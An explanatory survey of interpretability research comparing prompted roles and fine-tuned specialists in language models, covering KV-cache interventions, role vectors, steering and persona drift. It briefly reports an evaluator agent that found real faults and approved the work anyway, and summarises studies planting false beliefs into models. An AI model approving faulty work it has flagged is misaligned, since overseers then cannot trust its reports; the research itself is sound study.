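# Prompted roles and fine-tuned specialists: how deeply each changes a language model

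## Prompted roles, trained specialists and four tests of depth

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. In a multi-agent system, several copies of such a model share a task and pass their output to one another, and each copy usually has a role. Developers can assign the role in a prompt, with a few lines of instructions at the start of the text the copy reads, or they can train a separate version of the model for the job. Prompting is more common. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods and named AutoGen and MetaGPT among the frameworks that rely on prompts.

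A prompted critic and a trained critic may well produce the same review of the same program. But the role sits in a different place in each, which affects how long it lasts and how researchers can detect it.

### One team, built twice

A small team of language-model agents might build a web page where patients book appointments. A planner turns the request into a list of steps, a coder writes the program for each step, and a critic runs it and reports faults, after which the coder tries again. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar team. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and filed bugs. Claude filled all three roles, with different instructions for each.

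If the developer builds the booking team with prompts, one model runs three times. Each agent has a *prompted role*, which means that only text in the model's context (everything the model can read while it writes) assigns the role. If the developer builds the team with training, there are three versions of the model. Each is a *trained specialist* whose weights have changed for one role, and the team has *separate weights*. In a team with *shared weights*, the developer combines training and prompting, using one trained set of weights for every role and a different prompt for each.

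It helps to write the model as a function, f(x; w). Here x is the context and w stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. The output is a probability for every possible next token. Let r be the critic's role text and x everything else it reads, such as the plan and the code. Then:

- the prompted critic is f(r + x; w), the same function with a longer input;
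- the trained critic is f(x; w + Δw), a different function, where Δw is the change that training made.

Most real specialists combine a prompted role with trained weights. Zhao and colleagues gave every agent a role-specific prompt whether or not it had its own weights, so their trained agents are f(r + x; w + Δw). To measure what training added, one has to compare such an agent with the original model given the same prompt, because a comparison with the unprompted model would also include the prompt's effect.

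The border between x and w is less clean than the notation suggests. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a stretch of context has the same effect on a block of the network as a small, very simple change to one of the block's weight matrices. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a block modelled on Google's Gemma. A prompt therefore acts like a temporary edit of the weights. But the equivalent edit differs from token to token, and the computer never calculates or stores it, so w is unchanged after the run.

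### What happens inside a run

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process a text position by position. Each token position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, which is a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the new vector after each layer as the sum of the old vector, the output of the attention module, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. The temporary numbers a model computes during a run, including the residual stream, are its *activations*.

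Attention carries information from one position to another. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), each token produces a key, which works like an index entry for the information at that position, and a value, which holds the information itself. A later token produces a query, which the model matches against the earlier keys. The model then adds the corresponding values to the later token's residual stream, weighted by how well each key matches. This is how an instruction at the top of the critic's context can affect the verdict it writes ten thousand tokens later.

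The model stores those keys and values in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache holds no information beyond what the residual stream already contains. During a run, then, a prompted role consists of its text and the activations that follow from it. If the developer deletes the cache but keeps the text, the model can recompute those activations.

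### How training reaches the weights

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on example outputs that the model learns to imitate. For the critic, the training data might be several thousand programs, each paired with a good review. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token of the review, given the program and the review's earlier tokens.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and training makes each one more or less likely according to a reward, so no example answers are needed. An outcome reward depends only on the result, such as the share of tests that a finished program passes. Zhao and colleagues had the model sample four candidates at each turn and compared each candidate's reward with the group average. If four programs pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their tests, the average is 50%, so training makes the first program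 more likely and the last less likely, and makes no adjustment for the middle two. Each role had its own reward. In their coding team, the coder's reward was its program's pass rate, and the tester's depended on whether a program known to be correct passed the tests it had written. Both also received a reward for the team's result.

Neither method requires training every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called a *LoRA adapter*. In place of a weight matrix W₀, the model uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For example, if W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. In an adapter of rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 entries, so the adapter has 131,072 parameters, or one for every 128 in the full matrix. The product BA is the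 same size as W₀ and can alter any entry in it, but the low rank means that the adapter's additions to the output can only combine 16 directions.

This means separate weights need less storage than the phrase suggests. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, would take about 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters, and about 35 terabytes as full copies. An operator can also subtract one adapter and add another, so the booking team's three specialists could be one frozen model with three small files.

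### Instruments for looking inside

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They might record the residual stream while the model processes a thousand programs, half of them faulty, and fit a probe that separates the two halves. If the probe succeeds on new programs, information about faults is present at that point in the network. Barez and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, and that a complicated probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it.

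In *steering*, researchers intervene by adding a vector to the model's activations during a run and watching whether its behaviour changes. The vector is often a difference of averages. A *role vector*, for example, is a model's average activation when given a role minus its average activation without the role. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction instead. *Model diffing* compares a model's internals before and after training.

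Researchers often use *KL divergence* to measure how far a role shifts a model's output. It measures how different one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Suppose the critic's next token must be "approve" or "reject", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the role text and 0.5 and 0.5 without it. The divergence of the prompted distribution from the unprompted one is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives about 0.51.

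### Four tests of depth

A trained role lasts longer than a prompted one because training changes the model's weights and a prompt does not. The interesting differences appear only when we test for particular ways in which a role could be shallow, and a role may pass one test and fail another.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed something similar for facts in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false claims in a language model, for example that cakes bake at 450°F, either by system prompt or by training on synthetic documents. They then tested whether the model applied the claim to related tasks, maintained it when challenged and represented it as it represents true statements. The first test distinguished the methods poorly, since prompted models also applied most of the false claims when they wrote code or made estimates. The other two are used below under the names endurance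 and representation. Roles need two more tests, removal and causation. *Depth* here means how far a role passes all four.

**Removal.** Does the role survive when someone deletes its text? A prompted role cannot survive complete deletion, because the model is then back to f(x; w). But deletion is often incomplete. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies persistent agents that lose their system-level persona text when a session resumes, a fault that several agent frameworks have had. The old conversation stays in the context, and the persona is still readable there. Similarly, a critic with ten harsh reviews in its transcript may write an eleventh without any instruction to be harsh, so a strict test must also clear the transcript.

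There is good evidence that training can build a prompt's effect into a model's weights. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a prompt to match the token probabilities of a model that had one, by minimizing the KL divergence between them. One of their prompts gave instructions for answering medical questions, which is closer to a job than a character. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. After training, it scored 76.3% without the prompt. However, *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that models trained this way often get worse when the original prompt is restored, even on problems they had been solving.

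The test is slightly biased against prompts because it deletes text but leaves weights unchanged. Unloading a LoRA adapter removes the specialist as completely as deleting a prompt removes the role.

**Representation.** This test uses probes to check whether the model's internal content has changed. Any prompt changes activations somehow, so a probe that merely detects the words "you are a critic" is uninformative. The probe should target something the role ought to alter, such as whether the model internally represents a piece of code as faulty.

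Even then, the result can depend on the choice of probe. When Slocum and colleagues applied ordinary truth probes, the probes classified most prompted claims as true, much as they did trained-in claims. They then trained stricter probes to look for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected the prompted claims and all but the most plausible trained ones. For characters, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report a different result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had models play figures with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle, and found that prompting and SFT both changed the models' statements but had little effect on the internal representation of truth. Training therefore does not guarantee that a model passes this test.

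**Causation.** Researchers remove the altered part, or add it to a model that lacks it, and check whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues tie removal to necessity and addition to sufficiency. The role vector was necessary if subtracting it makes the critic stop reporting faults, and sufficient if adding it to the bare model produces fault reports. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because networks often hold the same information in several places and a spare copy may sustain the behaviour.

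Researchers can also intervene on whole sets of weights. Zhao and colleagues swapped the weights of two specialists trained to find paths across a grid as a team, one using tools and the other checking and acting. The team solved 96.0% of the tasks before the swap and 6.0% after it, while the untrained team, which had only prompts, solved 10.0%. The swap shows that the roles depended on the weights, but it is too coarse to show which part of the weights mattered.

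**Endurance** is whether the role holds over many turns and under pressure. Prompted characters tend to fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona gradually came to answer more like the same models without one. Prompted roles give way faster under pressure. In a four-turn debate against a second model, prompted models often gave up the claims that Slocum and colleagues had planted, whereas document-trained models mostly kept theirs unless the claim was absurd. *Open Character Training* (2025) also reports that trained characters were more robust than prompted or steered ones.

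All of this concerns characters and facts, and prompted roles may hold up better in a coding team. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used activations to track a model's drift from its default assistant persona. The model drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in those about coding. Because the study followed the default persona, it offers only a hint about how a prompted critic would fare.

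### Depth and competence

None of the four tests measures whether an agent does its job well. A role label alone does not reliably raise accuracy, and a model deeply trained for a role can still perform it badly.

The evaluator in the Anthropic team is an example of a prompted role. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent", the engineer wrote. In early runs it found real faults and then approved the work anyway. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt, until the grading was reasonable. The evaluator became much better at its job, but the role was no deeper than before, because deleting the prompt would have undone all of the improvement.

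Training can make a team of models perform worse than prompting alone. When Zhao and colleagues trained a coder and a tester with a standard RL algorithm, the team's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 17.6% with prompts alone to 10.3%. They attributed the drop to the algorithm comparing candidates from conversations that had already diverged. A version that compared only candidates with the same role, turn and history raised accuracy to 18.1%, barely above the prompt-only score.

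## What a role prompt changes during a single run

A role prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged and affects the model only through the activations of the current run. Researchers can trace this effect from the words of the role to the first words of the answer. Most have done so with characters, identities or occupations, because a one-line persona is easy to swap for another. In these studies, the persona closest to a team's critic is a senior engineer who reviews a software design.

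### From the role's words to the answer

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word of a system prompt to make a small Llama model answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They picked questions that the model got right under one identity and wrong under another. Then they reran the model under the identity that led to the wrong answer, replaced one component's output with its output from the correct run, and measured how far the correct answer's score recovered. The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention modules in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects.

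In the first layer, copying the MLP's output at the identity word alone had almost as large an effect as copying it at every position. The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers. This suggests that an early MLP turns the word into a richer description, and that attention in the middle layers then carries the description to the positions where the model chooses its answer. The probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower, on average, with negative identities than with positive ones.

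Research on character traits also points to attention. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracked the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a persona such as "evil". The direction changes abruptly at one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model) and stays constant after that.

If attention carries the persona, swapping the stored keys and values (the KV cache) should swap the persona too. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, tried this on a 32-layer Llama model. They prompted it to be a terse emergency nurse and asked why a sourdough starter had died. While it answered, they overwrote part of its KV cache with the cache from a second run, in which the model played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. Swapping layers 1 to 8 produced almost none of the graduate's verbal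 habits. Swapping layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of them per 100 words, in reasonably varied prose. Swapping layers 21 to 31 also produced some, but the text became very repetitive.

The second cache held the graduate's words as well as the graduate's prompt, so the words, rather than the prompt, could have transferred the persona. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both caches held the same generated words and differed only in the system prompt. The middle layers still transferred the persona, at 10.7 habits per 100 words, and the early layers transferred nothing. This is the most direct evidence that the cache carries a prompted persona, though it comes from one model and one pair of personas. Many of the counted habits are hesitations such as "um" and "oh no", which a malfunctioning model might also produce.

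### Adding a persona to a task

A role prompt in a team usually contains two things, a description of who the agent is and an instruction about what to do. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether the model handles them separately. For each persona X and task Y, Xu ran four prompts:

- baseline persona and baseline task (BB), where the persona is "a thoughtful person" and the task is to advise someone facing a difficult decision;
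- persona X with the baseline task (XB);
- the baseline persona with task Y (BY);
- persona X with task Y (XY).

Let h be the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The effect of the persona is Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB, the effect of the task is Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB, and the effect of both together is Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB. The interaction is whatever the sum of the separate effects fails to explain:

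Inter = Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the four runs gave (1, 1) for the baseline, (3, 1) with X, (1, 4) with Y and (3.2, 3.9) with both. Then Δ_X is (2, 0) and Δ_Y is (0, 3). Adding both to the baseline predicts (3, 4) for the combined prompt, and subtracting this prediction from the actual result gives an interaction of (0.2, −0.1). A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. If Xu had averaged Δ_X over many questions, the result would have been a role vector, which other researchers have extracted for occupations.

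To find out whether the interaction matters, Xu ran the combined prompt, replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with the additive prediction, and let the run continue. The measure was the KL divergence from the undisturbed run over the next ten tokens. Xu treats values under 0.1 as close to no disturbance at all. These are the medians for Gemma-2-2B, first for four characters (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) and then for eight occupations, each described in a long sentence:

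| Position replaced | Characters, layer 6 | Characters, layer 10 | Characters, layer 14 | Occupations, layer 10 | Occupations, layer 14 | Occupations, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

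Addition works well in the early and middle layers and gets steadily worse after that. The decline starts earliest at the last prompt token. Two small Qwen models show a similar pattern. For the occupations, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had medians of 0.030, 0.018 and 0.014 at the three positions in layer 7.

The persona and the task also push the residual stream in fairly different directions. For the occupations, at layer 14 of Gemma and the last prompt token, the cosine between Δ_X and Δ_Y was 0.171, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine between their sum and the true combined effect was 0.818. The interaction was not small in absolute terms, but leaving it out only slightly degraded the next few tokens.

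The lowest KL values could mean that the prediction was accurate, or only that the replaced vector hardly mattered. The persona text stays in the prompt during the whole test, so when Xu replaces a vector at layer 6, every later layer can still attend to that text and correct the error. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to leave the persona's part out of the vector and see whether anything changes. Xu did this in a separate test of what the model went on to write.

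### Why the vector cannot replace the text

Xu listed terms expected from each occupation, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer and "differential" for the doctor. The model wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of an occupation and something to review. With the ordinary prompt, 16 of the 24 answers (66.7%) contained at least one expected term. When Xu substituted the additive prediction at layer 14 of the last prompt token, 14 answers did (58.3%). When Xu instead subtracted Δ_X at that point, 15 did (62.5%). Without the persona text, only one did (4.2%).

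Removing the persona from the vector therefore did no more harm than substituting the prediction that included it. The additive prediction's good score on this measure is weak evidence that addition is correct. It shows that the persona's influence on the answer did not come from the vector at the last prompt token.

Xu also tried the reverse, adding the predicted vector to a prompt without the persona text. The median KL from the real persona's answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even the true vector, copied from a run with the persona, lowered it only to 2.64, so error in the additive prediction does not fully explain the small drop. Inserting the prediction at several layers at once did not help either, giving 2.81 with three layers and 3.01 with nine.

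The KV cache explains much of this. Changing a vector at layer 14 of one position alters only that position's keys and values in the layers above 14. The persona text's own cache entries stay unchanged in every layer, so a model that has lost Δ_X at the last prompt token can still read the persona from the cache at each later token. Deleting the text removes those entries. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they pushed the residual stream towards a target persona at layer 24 or 28 during generation. By the next token, the model's state had moved back by almost exactly the amount they had added.

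Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. The results support the slightly broader claim that the model keeps attending to positions it processed after reading the persona. In Xu's prompts the task follows the persona, so the model's representations of the task's tokens may contain some information about the persona, and deleting the persona text changes those representations too.

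*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Li gave models a rule, for example that an order can be cancelled only while its status is pending, and then a status. When Li changed the status and recomputed only its keys and values, the model still decided by the old status. Recomputing everything after the status produced the right decision. The model had evidently drawn its conclusion while reading the prompt and stored it in later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential of these positions recovered 74% to 79% of the decision, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 3.5%.

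Li tested policy fields, and nobody has run the same experiment on a role. If roles work the same way, the tokens after a critic's role text would hold part of its standards, already applied to the plan and code it has read. Reasoning at length might change that. When Li's models wrote out a chain of thought before deciding, refreshing only the status was enough, because the models looked up the status again as they reasoned.

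A model's own earlier replies can also sustain a persona. In a preliminary experiment, *Where is the Mind?* describes a Qwen model that had come to present itself as conscious during a conversation. The researchers edited the cached keys and values in 16 of its layers, only at the positions of its own past replies, to bring them closer to those of the normal assistant. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. The conversation text was the same in both cases. No role prompt created this persona, but the result fits the earlier observation that a transcript can sustain a role after its instructions are gone.

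A role doesn't need a lot of text. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights frozen and trained the input vector of one artificial token to replace a whole system prompt. They trained it so that the model would give the same token probabilities as with the full prompt and could reconstruct the prompt from the token. On 95 character profiles, the token's score was between 95% and 102% of the full prompt's, depending on the model.

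Those percentages overstate the token's effect where the model already scored well without a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.37 with no prompt, 69.29 with the full prompt and 66.17 with the token, so the token recovered about 65% of what the prompt had added. Qwen3-4B scored 38.75, 94.50 and 92.87, so the token recovered 97%. Both figures are far better than what Xu achieved with a cached vector, although the two studies measured different things. This is probably because Dong and colleagues trained their vector for the purpose and put it where the prompt had been. It passes through every layer and leaves keys and values in each, which every later token can attend to.

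### Do clinical roles reason differently?

A persona that affects a model's answer may change only the wording. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten clinical role prompts, from medical student to senior expert, on multiple-choice questions from three medical exams. In the main accuracy comparison, which used seven of the roles, accuracy generally stayed within two percentage points of the score without a role.

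They then looked for role-specific "neurons" (coordinates of the hidden state) in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the hidden state over all tokens, with and without the role prompt, and took the absolute difference between the two averages for each coordinate. They chose the four layers with the largest average difference and, in each, the 5% of coordinates that had changed most. They then set those coordinates to zero and gave the model the exam again.

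Masking the resident's neurons hurt the resident no more than masking the student's neurons did, though it should have if the two roles relied on different pathways. For the largest model on one exam, masking each role's own neurons lowered accuracy by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the student and 4.6 for a "China doctor". Masking another role's neurons had much the same effect. The size of these drops is uncertain, since a separate table in the paper gives a drop of 46 points for four layers and 5% of neurons on the same exam. Liang and colleagues conclude that the roles share one reasoning process and differ in linguistic style.

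That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. A medical student and a chief physician who both know the answer should choose the same letter, even if they reasoned differently. Multiple-choice answers don't show which possibility they considered first, what they would have asked the patient or how sure they needed to be. Relying on these answers is like judging a software critic's method only by whether the critic finally approved the program.

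A second problem is that averaging over tokens can hide large changes at a few positions. Suppose a role changes one coordinate by 10 units at 8 decisive positions in a 400-token prompt and nowhere else. The average change is 0.2, so a coordinate that shifts by a meaningless 0.3 at every position would rank higher. Li's results suggest that decisive information can be located in just a few positions.

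The comparison between roles also depends on how much the selected neurons overlap. If the resident's and the student's lists are nearly the same, masking across roles is nearly the same as masking within a role, so equal drops are inevitable. Such an overlap would show that both roles alter the same coordinates, but one role might raise a coordinate that the other lowers, which absolute differences do not show.

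Liang and colleagues also compared the roles' hidden states directly, with a similarity measure called CKA, and found scores between 0.96 and 1.00. CKA subtracts the average of each set of states before comparing them, so if a role prompt added the same vector to the state for every question, CKA would be exactly 1, however long the vector was. Their clustering analysis could in principle detect such a shift, and it also found heavy overlap between roles. But the large differences between medical questions may hide a modest difference between roles.

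Role prompts did change decisions in a different kind of test. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a one-sentence prompt to tell five medical models to be an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. The models then sorted patients into those who should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or go to an emergency department. The roles raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered it on primary-care cases by about 10. The two effects largely cancelled out in the combined results, so a study that reports only overall accuracy could miss them.

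This suggests that role prompts affect more than style, but it is weak evidence that an emergency physician role gives the model a separate way of reasoning. A model that had only become more likely to choose "emergency" would gain on the first group of patients and lose on the second. Abdullahi and colleagues describe personas as behavioural priors, meaning a tilt towards certain answers, and they did not look inside the models. Both studies suggest that a clinical role can move the threshold for a decision, but no one has yet found a role-specific pathway behind it. Sturgeon and colleagues also found little internal change when they used truth probes on historical characters.

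### Does the change fade with depth?

Liang and colleagues found that hidden states with and without a role prompt differed most in the early and middle layers and converged towards the end. In the largest model, the differences lasted through roughly the first 25 layers and had mostly disappeared after layer 35. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for expert roles in *ORPP*. Their method refines expert roles on a few sample questions with the help of a reward model, then has a model write a role for each exam question. When they plotted the hidden states for a set of difficult science questions, those with and without a role began to separate in the early layers, formed two clear clusters in the middle layers and partly merged in the deepest layers.

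Duan and colleagues' evidence is a plot made with t-SNE, a technique that keeps near neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances. They give no number for how far the clusters separate. The plot also compares having a role with having none, so it does not show how one role differs from another. Duan and colleagues interpret the merging as a sign that the model approaches the question in different ways. Liang and colleagues interpret a similar pattern as a sign that it does not, and the pattern alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

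The effect of task instructions on a model's internal state grows with depth. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same stories with two different questions, such as what the topic was and what emotion the text expressed. They recorded the state at the last prompt token in every layer. In their three language models and three vision-language models, the difference between the states under the two prompts was tiny in the early layers and grew almost continuously up to the final layer.

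They then tested which transformations could turn the states under one prompt into the states under the other. They started with a translation, which adds the same vector to every story's state, and then allowed rotation and uniform scaling, separate stretching of each axis, an affine map (which can mix all the dimensions) and finally a small neural network. Translation explained the largest share of the change, but it preserves the distance between any two stories, so it cannot by itself bring together the sad ones that the topic question had kept apart. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the new grouping. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the transformed states into a run, translation alone moved many answers towards the second question, and the more flexible maps generally moved them further.

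The growth and the fading may both occur because the last layers prepare the next token. A question about topic and a question about emotion require different next tokens, so the states must move apart. A resident and a chief physician answering the same multiple-choice question should produce the same letter, so their states are likely to converge, even if the intermediate computation differed. The measurements also differ, since Cheng and Kriegeskorte used only the last prompt token and Liang and colleagues averaged over all prompt tokens.

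If this is right, the roles in a software team should behave more like the instructions than like the doctors. Given the same program, a critic has to begin a verdict and a coder a line of code, so their last-token states should diverge towards the top of the network. Any two agents with different output formats would diverge this way, so a better test of how deep the roles go would ask both agents the same question, such as whether line 12 contains a fault, and compare how their middle layers represent the program.

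## Roles as directions in activations: detection, steering and drift

Researchers have to ask every role the same questions to find out what a role changes inside a model. Otherwise, an apparent difference between a lawyer and a cashier may only come from asking one about contracts and the other about tills. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) put the same questions to six occupations, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor and a cashier. They assigned each occupation by system prompt to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and extracted a role vector for each. The vectors were easy to tell apart, but on Llama they were almost useless for steering.

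### Extracting a role vector

Each role answered 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other five. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role. The researchers kept the coherent answers that scored 2 or 3, and then built the vector in three steps:

1. For each question, they took the model's activation during the answer in role and subtracted its activation during its default answer to the same question. This removes most of what the question itself contributes.
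2. They averaged these differences over the 15 in-domain questions, and separately over the 75 out-of-domain questions. An answer's weight was proportional to its score, so a 3 counted one and a half times as much as a 2.
3. They averaged the two results equally: v = 0.5 × v_in + 0.5 × v_out. In a simple average over all the questions, the 75 out-of-domain ones would have dominated.

The researchers repeated the extraction 30 times per role. At a sampling temperature of 1, where the model's answers vary from run to run, two vectors for the same role were typically 12 to 25 degrees apart. The vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, who share a field but not a job, were 49 to 53 degrees apart on Qwen, depending on the layer, and 37 degrees apart on Llama. Those for the two professors were 54 to 58 degrees apart on Qwen and 42 on Llama. When the researchers held out one extraction and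 matched it to the nearest role average, they got the right role every time.

The role also affected activations on questions outside its field. On Qwen, the average cosine similarity between vectors from in-domain and out-of-domain questions was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. On Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The main exception was Llama's cashier, whose out-of-domain vectors often matched another role better.

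This is good evidence that prompted occupations pass the test of representation, but the subtraction compares activations from two different answers. Only the lawyer's answer is full of the lawyer's phrases, so part of the vector may reflect vocabulary rather than a different way of handling the question. Sun and colleagues controlled for this in their cache experiment by giving both runs the same words, but the occupational study has no such control. On Qwen, the role prompt also replaces a line that tells the model it is Qwen, so the vector may partly encode that line's absence.

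### Steering with the vector

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then removed the role prompt and added the vector to the residual stream at every generated token, at layers 19 to 21 of Qwen or layer 12 of Llama. An answer counted as a success if the judge found it fully in role and coherent. On Qwen, at a temperature of 1, the vector raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain of 22.8 points before rounding. A random vector of the same length had no clear effect. The role vector did not raise scores for the other five roles.

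The role prompt did at least as well as the vector. On Qwen, their overall success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but on questions from the role's own field, the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. The two were nearly equal on the other questions, which made up five sixths of the total. On Llama, the vector's best gain was 7.0 points, which it achieved only when the model always chose the most probable token, and the prompt beat it by about 20 points.

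Combining the prompt and the vector worked best for single answers. Adding the vector at low strength raised success by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone in every setting where the answers stayed coherent enough to count. On Qwen, it also raised the share of answers below the coherence threshold from 3.1% to 9.8%.

The six role vectors shared one direction, which accounted for between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length. In Qwen, injecting only this shared part raised success by 4.4 points, while injecting only the role-specific part raised it by 16.9. Most of what a role prompt adds to the average activation may therefore be a general shift away from the model's default state, while a smaller part makes the answer sound like, for example, a lawyer's.

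### Readable roles that barely steer

Llama's vectors were stable and separable, so a monitor could use them to tell which occupation a prompt had assigned, but adding them hardly changed the answers. In an exploratory search over 103 combinations of layer and strength, none raised Llama's average role score above the unsteered model's, whereas 37 of 70 did on Qwen. The researchers also built a vector for answering in French. At its best strength, it produced clean French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers, but it produced no clean French on Llama at any strength. The steering problem therefore isn't specific to occupations, and a vector that can detect a role may still fail to steer the model.

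The weakness may come from the method rather than the model. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that Anthropic's earlier *Persona vectors* (2025) steered the same Llama model with a different kind of contrast. It extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, an automated pipeline writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of instructions. Adding it strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This method is harder to apply to an occupation, which has no natural opposite, so the obvious baseline to subtract is the default assistant.

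A vector can also change performance without clearly representing the role. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 roles, nearly all of them occupations, in seven models. They compared activations on requests that someone in the role, such as a chemist, might write with activations on generic requests. The model was never told to be a chemist, so the vectors probably capture a subject as much as a role. They then added each vector at many layers and positions, kept the version that most improved multiple-choice accuracy in the matching subject, and asked the steered model what a meaningless symbol represented. A judge recognised the intended role in the reply for only 16% of the vectors that had improved accuracy.

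The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. The mathematician's vector raised Qwen-7B's mathematics score from about 24% to 30%, a relative gain of 25%, on four-option questions where guessing gives 25%. The electronics technician's vector raised it just as much. Potertì and colleagues also chose the best vectors using the same questions they used to report the gains, which favours vectors that scored well by chance. Ablation gave mixed results. Removing the statistician's direction lowered the mathematics score by 25% and the psychology score by 70%, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a statistician's skills.

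### Why a constant vector differs from a prompt

A role vector is an average, and steering usually adds the same vector at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt instead has a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. They took answers that a model had written under a prompt, ran the same text through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token.

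Suppose a prompt shifts an activation by 5 units at two tokens out of ten and leaves the other eight unchanged. The average shift is 1, but a constant vector that adds 1 at every token is too weak at those two and disturbs the other eight. Making the vector five times stronger gives the right shift at the two tokens but disturbs the rest even more, which may be one reason steered text so easily becomes incoherent.

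Heyman and Vandeputte made the steering strength depend on the current activation. Constant steering computes h + αz, where h is the activation at a token, z is the steering direction and α is a fixed number. Their version computes h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) is the output of a small trained function and can be zero. They trained z and λ to make the steered activations match those of the prompted model. The table gives scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each steering method adjusted to produce text as coherent as the prompt did. A higher score means the trait was more strongly present.

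| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained token-specific strength, one layer | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained token-specific strength, every layer | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 95.7 | 71.6 |

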